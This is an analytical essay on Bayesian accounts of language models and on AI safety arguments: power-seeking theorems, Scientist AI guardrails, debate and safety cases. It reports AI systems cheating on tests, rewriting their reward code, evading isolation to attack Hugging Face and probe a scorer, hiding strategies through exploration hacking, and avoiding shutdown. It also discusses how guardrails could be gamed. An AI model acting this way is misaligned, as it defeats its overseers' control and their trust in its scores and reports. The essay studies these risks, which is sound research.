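For ordinary language models, nobody can compute the correct posterior. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used a test that doesn't need it, based on the martingale property. A Bayesian model's current prediction should equal the average of its predictions after it has generated more data itself. For example, if a model is predicting coin flips, the flips it generates contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change its forecast.

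In the coin example, the forecast is 2/3. If the next invented flip is heads, the forecast rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, it falls to 4/7. The average is

$$\frac23\times\frac57+\frac13\times\frac47=\frac23,$$

so the property holds. A model that answered 70 percent after heads and 50 percent after tails would average 63 percent, and its forecast would drift.

Exchangeability implies the martingale property, so a model that violates this property can't be doing Bayesian inference about independent draws, whatever its prior. But satisfying it doesn't show that a model's predictions are correct. The network that only counts satisfies it, since $\frac34\times\frac45+\frac14\times\frac35=\frac34$, yet gives the wrong answer for these coins.

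Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of GPT-3. Each prompt described the distribution, stated that the draws were independent and listed some observations. The models then continued the list, usually 200 times per setting. The researchers compared the drift with the range that a Bayesian reference model stays within 95 percent of the time. They ran only some of the tests on GPT-4.

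| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| 50 coin flips, then 25 generated | Mostly within the Bayesian range, but GPT-4 was outside it for biases of 0.3 and 0.5 |
| 50 coin flips, then 100 generated | More frequent violations |
| 100 numbers from a bell curve, then 50 generated | Clear violations by every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Written records of symptoms and disease | Violations by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

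They also measured how uncertainty about the coin's bias shrinks as the prompt gets longer. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral were closer to Bayesian. On coin flips, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3, possibly because instruction tuning trains models for a goal other than predicting text.

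Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their evidence is convincing against an exact match, but less so against an approximate one. They point out that small slips accumulate. If a model had a 1 percent chance of slipping at each step, 63 percent of 100-step continuations would contain a slip. The Bayesian range also reflects only sampling error, so with enough samples any imperfect model would fall outside it, however little the imperfection mattered.

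An ideal predictor of internet text might also fail the test. People often make up lists that they describe as coin flips, and these lists alternate too often. A predictor that allowed for this could violate the martingale property and still have the lowest possible loss on text. The test therefore shows that these models don't treat the lists as independent draws, but it doesn't show that they are poor Bayesian predictors of text.

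### Newer models

Theoretical work has continued in both directions, including *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) and *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025). *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a Bayesian account of large models in practical settings.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a version of the martingale test on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using multiple-choice questions. They had each model answer the same question many times in a single list and tracked the probability of each option. In their main example, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They reduced the drift by putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt and, separately, by fine-tuning the model to make its early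 predictions match its later ones.

The table compares these methods on Llama-3.1-8B with asking each question once. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The three figures in each cell are for TinyMMLU, AI2-ARC and CommonsenseQA.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 61.2 / 80.5 / 78.0 | 24.6 / 12.5 / 10.7 |
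| Repeated answers | 46.0 / 62.6 / 50.0 | 17.6 / 16.2 / 12.7 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2 / 80.7 / 78.0 | 12.8 / 12.6 / 19.7 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2 / 80.5 / 77.0 | 15.7 / 8.5 / 6.7 |

Kim and colleagues describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief. But without seeds, the model settled on probabilities that were 15 to 28 points less accurate than a single answer. A model could also satisfy the martingale property exactly by picking its first answer at random and repeating it forever. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference, and that reducing violations doesn't always improve calibration.

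*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) points out that the test requires a model's own predictions of future data. A standard transformer for in-context reinforcement learning doesn't produce these predictions, so the test can't be applied to it. The paper introduces two variants that produce them.

### Conditioning a predictive model

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines how people might use a powerful predictor safely. They would choose a prompt that makes useful text likely, instead of training the model to pursue a goal. The prompt might describe a report by careful human researchers who had solved a problem in AI safety, and the model would predict what the report contained.

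The main danger follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the predictor gives a 1 percent chance that a malign superintelligence already exists and writes texts like the one requested. Suppose also that one in a million human texts contains a brilliant plan, compared with one in a thousand of the superintelligence's texts. If a text contains a brilliant plan, the chance that the superintelligence wrote it is then about 91 percent, so an accurate predictor would produce what a malign AI would write.

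This danger is called simulation risk. Asking the predictor for more increases the risk because it means conditioning on something less likely. It can still be worthwhile if the predictor assigns a probability well below 50 percent to a malign superintelligence already existing.

Better training doesn't remove simulation risk, because the argument for that risk applies most directly to an exact Bayesian. But the strategy's benefits depend on accuracy for very unusual prompts, which barely affect the average loss. The paper separately lists the risk that "our predictive model is actually a deceptive agent", so it doesn't assume that training produces a predictor.

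### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes deliberately building a Bayesian predictor, called Scientist AI. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. It could help scientists, or act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate is too high.

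The long-term plan is to train Scientist AI from scratch. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that such designs differ significantly from the standard way of building leading models. The successes or failures of ordinary language models, including GPT-4's martingale violations, are therefore not direct evidence for or against Scientist AI.

The world model's prior favours short theories, and the training objective reaches its global minimum only at the Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues write that "with more and more compute, it converges to the correct prediction". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), published by Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, gives a more formal version of the argument. The steps of the combined argument place very different requirements on training.

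| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause | A suitable training procedure, whatever the weights |
| Each question has one correct answer, so a hidden agent has no room to choose | The exact posterior |
| Theories with hidden agendas barely affect the answers | A good prior and roughly correct averaging |
| Confident errors become rare | Convergence on the questions people will ask |
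| A guardrail with a safety margin blocks harmful actions | A known limit on errors in harm estimates |
| Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor | No convergence, but two other quantities must be small |

The second step is the most fragile. Bengio and colleagues worry that if several answers were equally good under the training objective, a hidden agent could choose among them to influence the world. A unique minimum rules this out for a network that reaches it exactly, but a network near the minimum can still give different answers with almost the same loss. Suppose the true posterior probability that an action causes harm is 1 percent, the guardrail blocks anything above 0.5 percent, and the network answers 0.1 percent. The guardrail then allows an action it should block, yet the expected log loss on that question is only 0.014 nats above the minimum. If one question in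 a thousand is like this, the average loss rises by 14 millionths of a nat.

The argument about hidden agendas tolerates more error. Paul Christiano had suggested that some theories might fit all the data but also encode goals of their own. Bengio and colleagues reply that an agenda makes a theory longer, and ten extra bits reduce its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. In an exact Bayesian average, a theory weighted at 0.1 percent can change a predicted probability by at most about 0.1 percentage points. An approximate average would still give most of this protection, but a network that had settled on a single theory would not. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

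They also acknowledge that finite training may miss good theories. They compare finding every good theory to searching for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, because the searcher can never be sure that none remain. They suggest starting the system with all existing human theories and using confidence intervals to set stricter guardrail thresholds. The intervals should help where a known theory is slightly wrong, but may not where the only theory that predicts harm is missing, since nothing in the average would then indicate danger. At the time, the proposed training methods had also worked only for short theories in narrow domains.

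According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Bayes-optimal agents are neutral toward ambiguity, so they treat a poorly understood risk of 1 percent like a well-understood one. Even with the exact posterior, then, any extra caution about poorly understood risks has to come from the guardrail's threshold.

### A bound for imperfect predictors

In the 2026 paper, the training data distinguish direct observations from records that someone made a claim, so the predictor can estimate whether the claim is true instead of learning to repeat it. Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume that the predictor "converges to the Bayesian posterior" on the questions it will face in use. They then prove that, as it converges, it becomes vanishingly rare for the predictor to be very confident when the posterior isn't. The proof is short because each such case requires an error of at least a fixed size, and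 convergence makes errors of that size rare.

They caution that some rare questions could still get overconfident answers. This matters for a guardrail, because an AI searching for a plan that passes might find exactly those questions. (The paper leaves adversarial questions outside its scope.)

The main safety theorem doesn't assume convergence. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. At any point in training,

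$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialized predictors are grouped by loss. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" once such a $C$ exists, so the argument depends on whether the product of $R$ and $C$ is small.

They argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

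But one flaw can cause many errors. If 1 percent of predictors treated slow manipulation as harmless, that flaw might lead them to make all 10,000 errors, so the share making every error would be 1 percent. According to an appendix to the paper, the estimate can fail if harmful errors line up with directions in which predictors vary easily.

As for $C$, Bengio and colleagues see no reason for training to favour dangerous predictors, because it contains no signal that rewards harmful consequences. They likewise answer the objection that real posteriors are only approximate by arguing that approximation error doesn't create a reward for steering the world. This is a good answer to the worry about hidden goals, even for an imperfect predictor. It is weaker as an argument that $C$ is small, because training can favour some solutions over others with the same loss without rewarding their consequences.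 The three models that balanced letters at different rates showed how much behaviour can vary at equal loss. If $R$ were $10^{-20}$ and $C$ were $10^{20}$, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

Readers who doubt the claim about $C$ can rely instead on a simpler result, which guarantees safety in the limit if the predictor converges and the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. The second condition may not hold. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects added up, the odds of harm would rise 148-fold, although every answer might pass the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say developers would have to check or assume this condition for each use.

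### What could support the step to a trained predictor

The most direct test of the convergence assumption would use artificial worlds whose posterior researchers can calculate. They could train predictors with increasing amounts of compute and measure the errors on rare questions about harm, as well as the average loss. If the largest errors shrank along with the average, that would support the assumption. Work by LeBrun and colleagues suggests that they might not, because the errors of the language models they tested grew as sequences became rarer.

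With real data, researchers could train several predictors independently on the same dataset with the same prior and compare their answers to the same questions. If one put the probability of harm at 1 percent and another at 5 percent, at least one would be off by 2 percentage points or more, whatever the true posterior was. Agreement would be weaker evidence of accuracy, since the predictors could share a bias.

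Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors among models with similar loss as a test. Finding many among independently trained models would show that $C\times R$ isn't small, but not which factor was responsible. They acknowledge that finding none can't certify safety. Even 300 independent training runs without a dangerous predictor would only support a rate below about 1 percent, and few developers could afford to train a large model 300 times.

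## Safety arguments from optimal policies and game equilibria

The designers of Scientist AI want it to have no goals of its own, partly because an agent with goals might resist being switched off. The best-known mathematical support for that worry is a theorem about optimal agents. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

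### Counting reward functions

Suppose an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently. If it goes right, it enters a hallway with three doors, each leading to a room where it can stay forever. The optimal policy leads to whichever of these four end states has the highest reward. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 3/4 probability that the optimal policy goes right.

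Turner and colleagues don't need random rewards. Take any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the end states. Six of them put the 10 on shutdown, and 18 put it in one of the rooms. Turner and colleagues call such a set of rearrangements an orbit and imagine its members voting on what the agent should do. Their main theorem, for agents that maximize long-run average reward, is that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, the larger set never loses the vote. (The theorem guarantees only that it doesn't lose. The 18 to 6 comes from counting this example directly.)

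They define the power of a state $s$ as the average reward an optimal agent could get from there, across many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V_R^*$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards, with rewards discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the expected value of one draw, and the hallway has a power of 0.75, the expected highest of three draws. More power doesn't always make an action better. Turner and colleagues give an environment where the action leading to more power is optimal only a third of the time.

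In the hallway example, the result doesn't require exact optimality. An agent whose average reward is always within 0.1 of the best possible still has to go right whenever the best room beats shutdown by more than 0.1, which happens 65 percent of the time.

But this assumes that the agent is nearly optimal at this particular choice. An agent can do very well on average in training without ever facing a choice about shutdown, in which case its training reward doesn't limit what it does when it faces one. The count also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they expect their main conclusions to generalize.

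Turner later became much more critical of drawing conclusions about trained policies from optimal ones. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner says the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". The theorems are still correct, but Turner objects to using them as forecasts.

### Training that can aim at many outcomes

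By then Turner had already helped to remove optimality from the argument. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider any process that takes some setting $\theta$, such as a reward function, and leads to an outcome. Suppose that for every setting that favours outcomes $A$, there are $n$ rearrangements of it that favour outcomes $B$, and that these rearrangements are all different. Each vote for $A$ then comes with $n$ votes for $B$, so within every orbit

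$$\#\{\theta \text{ favouring } B\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta \text{ favouring } A\}.$$

They call such a process retargetable. In the hallway, $n$ is 3, because swapping shutdown's reward with that of any room changes the decision.

The condition covers far more than optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli show that it holds for a simple learning algorithm that tries actions, estimates their rewards and settles on the best. It also holds for an agent that ignores reward and picks an end state at random. In the hallway, that agent avoids shutdown three times in four, as often as an optimal agent does when its rewards are random. The "tendency to seek power" in the title therefore refers to how many outcomes lie in each direction, and doesn't imply that the agent wants anything.

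Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods are usually more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, however much reward each item gives, so it isn't retargetable away from that room. An algorithm that can explore the whole level would leave the room for many choices of reward. By the same reasoning, today's agents might be harmless only because they can't yet learn the actions that would keep them running.

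This is a plausible account of why capability matters, but a result about most settings may not hold for the settings that people choose. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a decision rule with a dial from 1 to 6 that chooses death only at 1. Five of the six settings lead to survival, but that fraction doesn't predict the outcome if the operator always sets the dial to 1. They also describe it as speculation that changing the reward would change a capable agent's internal goals correspondingly. Researchers could check this in small environments by retraining the same network with the rewards of different outcomes swapped and seeing whether its choices change accordingly.

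### Goals that fit the training data

Training rules out some goals, so Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) counts only the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The paper assumes that the agent learns one of these goals at random and then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on.

Their proof uses the fact that an agent can shut down only once but can return to some other states repeatedly. Suppose it could visit such a state often enough to collect its reward $V$ times, after discounting, with $V>1$. (If it can stay there from the next step on and $\gamma=0.9$, then $V=10$.) With no negative rewards, shutting down can be the better choice only if

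$$r_{\text{shutdown}}\;\ge\; V\,r_{\text{other}},$$

so shutdown has the higher reward. Now swap the two rewards. The agent can collect the larger one $V$ times by staying on, so shutting down is no longer optimal. If there are $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that don't, and the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals, ignoring ties. With 99 such states, that is 99 percent.

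The swaps are valid only because none of these states occurred in training, so changing their rewards leaves the training behaviour optimal. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new situation and that shutdown is new to it. If developers include shutdown in training, the proof no longer applies as it stands.

The assumption of a random goal is harder to defend. It makes the rewards of unseen states interchangeable, as if training had no influence on them, but neural networks usually treat new inputs like similar ones they have seen. Krakovna and Kramar's own example also suggests that training matters. In the game CoinRun, an agent trained to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level ignored the coin when researchers moved it, and ran to the end instead. The agent had learned the wrong goal, but that goal was simple and closely connected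 to its training rather than a random assignment of rewards to unseen places. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice among their simplifying assumptions and ask for work on how likely each is to hold.

Philosophers have raised related doubts. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to such theorems. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the claim may predict little because in many situations no option clearly gives more power than the others. The claim should be more predictive if an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, which is unfortunately the case that matters most.

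The worry doesn't depend entirely on the theorems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with misaligned, wide-ranging goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, and so would earn high reward in training. It might seek power once it noticed that training had ended. This argument assumes that the agent has learned such goals and understands its situation, but not that it is optimal. Experiments on trained models are therefore the main way to test it.

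### Does reinforcement learning produce agents that want reward?

Many safety arguments assumed that a sufficiently well-trained agent would pursue its reward for its own sake, perhaps by seizing control of whatever computes it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that this doesn't follow from how training works. A common family of methods, policy gradients, changes the weights $w$ after an action $a$ by roughly

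$$\Delta w=\lambda\,A\,\nabla_w\ln\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $A$ measures how much better the result was than expected. The reward only determines how strongly the update reinforces the action. The network doesn't have to represent the reward, let alone value it.

Suppose an agent gets reward for putting trash in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led it to do so, which could be a habit of picking up trash, a goal of having a clean room or a desire for reward. All three produce the same behaviour in training, so selecting agents by their reward doesn't favour any of the three. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can't do both.

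Theorems guarantee that some reinforcement-learning algorithms reach the optimal policy, but Turner argues that their conditions fail in practice because they require the agent to try everything. For example, if pressing a button gives 100 times the reward of putting trash away, the optimal policy presses it. But an agent that presses it with a probability of one in a billion per attempt has only a 0.1 percent chance of ever doing so in a million training attempts, so it almost certainly keeps putting trash away.

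Critics replied that some systems do optimize reward, such as a program that searches through possible futures, computes the reward of each and picks the one with the highest. Turner agreed. The essay had already made an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer, and according to a note added in 2023, it addresses policy-gradient methods without an explicit model of the environment. Systems that combine trained networks with search are harder to classify. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* wrote that reinforcement learning "maximizes reward" in the sense that a language model "minimizes cross-entropy". Both phrases describe the training procedure, and the trained network needn't reason about either quantity.

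I think Turner is right that it isn't true by definition that trained models seek reward, but the essay doesn't show that today's models are unlikely to do so. Language models are trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so some of their reasoning may already concern reward, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning. Turner noted in the essay that pretraining changes the starting point in ways the analysis hadn't covered.

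### What agents do about their scores

By 2025, language models commonly cheated on programming tasks, for example by hard-coding the test answers instead of writing a working program. This increases their scores, but it doesn't establish that a high score is their goal, because training may simply have reinforced shortcuts that worked. Tampering with the code that calculates the reward would be more direct evidence, but it was rare in early tests. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), models that had practised milder kinds of cheating rewrote their own reward function in well under 1 percent of trials.

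A large incident in July 2026 provided more troubling evidence. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. METR concludes that the main motive for the attack was apparently to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation adds that some agents gave other reasons,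 such as finding solutions to particular tasks or obtaining credentials.

These agents worked hard to get a passing score for work they hadn't done, which is some evidence that they were pursuing the score itself. However, an impossible task doesn't offer the choice in Turner's definition, because the agent can't complete it even if it wants to. Some agents also deliberately ended their own runs, at the risk of failing, so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that cares only about its own reward probably wouldn't do that. Their goal could have been to beat the scorer or to help the group, and the incident doesn't show which.

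No single incident of this kind could settle the general question either. About 95 percent of the activity came from one unusually persistent internal model, on one benchmark that rewards breaking into things. METR inferred motives mainly from the agents' written reasoning. It had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so it had to leave much of the work to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Commenters on the report on LessWrong also objected that the investigation's scope excluded how the behaviour arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs strengthened the misbehaviour.

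A more informative test would give a model a solvable task and make it choose between solving the task without credit and getting credit without solving it. Researchers would need to repeat this in many environments, with versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning. Even then, a model that recognized the test might choose differently elsewhere.

### Debate with perfect players

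Some safety proposals deliberately rely on an optimum, using a game in which honesty is the best strategy. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to debate a question before a human judge, who rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. Judging the debate could be much easier than answering the question.

Suppose one debater states the total of about a million numbers, and the other says it is wrong. The first must then give a total for each half. If the overall total is wrong, either the two new totals don't add up to it or at least one of them is also wrong, and the second debater points to the error. After 20 rounds of halving, the judge only has to check one number. A false claim always loses if the opponent can find the error at every step.

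Irving and colleagues make this precise with complexity theory. A judge who checks answers directly in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With optimal play, debate extends this to PSPACE, which includes every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. The paper also reports a small experiment in which a classifier had to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels. When two competing agents chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four.

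But optimal play can require impossible amounts of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the honest debater in the original framework might have to simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. They design protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent allowed exponentially more. This makes the honest strategy feasible to compute, which is necessary for training to reach that equilibrium but doesn't show that it will.

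Experiments with actual debaters have had mixed results. According to Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when the difference in information was small or absent.

### What a safety case needs instead of exact equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues ask what a developer would have to show in order to rely on debate. A safety case lays out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system won't cause serious harm where it will be used. Theirs is for a somewhat superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It makes four claims:

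1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from drifting above a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim follows from the first only if dishonesty lowers the debater's expected reward. Suppose every dishonest answer loses at least $m$ points of expected reward compared with the best available answer, and the debater's average reward is within $\delta$ of its best response. Then the share of dishonest answers is at most $\delta/m$, which is 1 percent when $\delta=0.002$ and $m=0.2$. If lying loses only 0.01 points, the same near-optimal debater could lie 20 percent of the time. A small distance from equilibrium is therefore reassuring only if lying lowers reward by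 a clear margin.

Measuring the distance is difficult because an agent might avoid strategies that would earn more reward, so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it wants to hide from people. Their case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, evidence that the agent isn't passing up substantial reward. They say nobody yet knows how to get one.

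One of their proposed checks is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward falls, it was open to strategies that ordinary training had missed. If its reward stays the same, that is encouraging, but the opponent may have failed to find the winning strategy or avoided it. (A GAN discriminator that can't tell real images from generated ones leaves a similar ambiguity.) Another check is to sample many attempts from a trusted model and keep the best, which gives a minimum for the reward that the debater should be able to reach. They also suggest training a separate model to predict the returns to exploration, searching the network's weights for signs of missed strategies, and building models that hack exploration to see which countermeasures work. None of these proves that a debater has found its best response, but several independent checks would make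 a serious gap less likely.

A dishonest debater might also use an obfuscated argument, splitting a false claim into a thousand steps, one of which is wrong, so that neither side can find the error in a feasible amount of time. In older protocols this could force a draw. Buhl and colleagues rely on a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks the claim into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. They believe this protocol makes obfuscated arguments a losing strategy. It requires that the final answer not be very sensitive to small changes in those probabilities, and otherwise gives no answer, which is safe but not useful. A developer could measure how often it gives no answer on real questions, and could plant flaws in long arguments to see how often the dishonest side still wins.

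The case also assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. One could test this with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judges don't. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) challenges the assumption. Its debate prompts fix the evidence, stance and conclusion of each turn, while a separate plan controls the style. If judges respond to style when the content is the same, the winning strategy includes persuasive style as well as honesty, and training closer to equilibrium would make the problem worse.

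Finally, a limit on the error rate is useful only if a few errors can't do great harm, so Buhl and colleagues restrict what the system can do. One copy can advise developers but can't run code. The other works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research report, after which the operators reset everything. At an error rate of 1 percent, 10,000 answers would include about 100 bad ones, so the company has to be able to tolerate that many, even if the system chose which ones to get wrong. The argument would not cover a system that could cause a catastrophe with one action.

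Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could currently make a strong safety argument this way. Their sketch still improves on citing the theorem about optimal play, because it replaces the assumption that the players are perfect with several separate claims that people can investigate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for justifying systems after development, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to reduce hazards. This criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which starts with the choice of setting and training method, although it concentrates on a single hazard.

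### A theorem for agents that sometimes fail

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, assumes that agents have a bounded failure rate, not that they are optimal. It proves that if such an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains the information needed to simulate its environment. The paper also gives algorithms for extracting that information.

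An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a lever works 70 percent of the time. We give the agent a goal it can meet by getting either at most $k$ successes in 100 pulls or more than $k$, and it must commit to one with its first action. A perfect agent picks whichever is more likely, so it switches when $k$ reaches about 70.

An agent that guarantees only half of the best possible chance of success can pick the wrong way only if that way is at least half as likely to succeed as the other. This restricts mistakes to values of $k$ from 68 to 71, so its choices still reveal the probability to within about 2 percentage points. This precision depends on the agent's competence at long and varied goals. With 10,000 pulls, the uncertainty falls to about 0.2 points, but with a single pull, its choice would reveal at most whether the lever works at least half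 the time.

This result weakens gradually as the agent gets worse, and its main condition is about behaviour that people can test. That condition is demanding because the limit on failure must hold for every goal in the relevant range. An agent that completes 95 percent of its tasks may fail completely at the other 5 percent, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about the parts of the environment that only those tasks would reveal. A program that plays one chess endgame perfectly from a stored table has only one goal, so it needn't contain a general model of chess.

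"Contain" here means only that the agent's choices determine the model, so an outsider could reconstruct it from them. This doesn't show that the network stores the model in a recognizable form or uses it when planning. The model also doesn't show what the agent will try to do with its knowledge. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

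*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and uses this to motivate training a language model specifically to simulate agents' environments. Such training may well help, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. If a sufficiently general agent must already contain a world model, then any method that produces such an agent also produces the world model, even if it never trains one separately.
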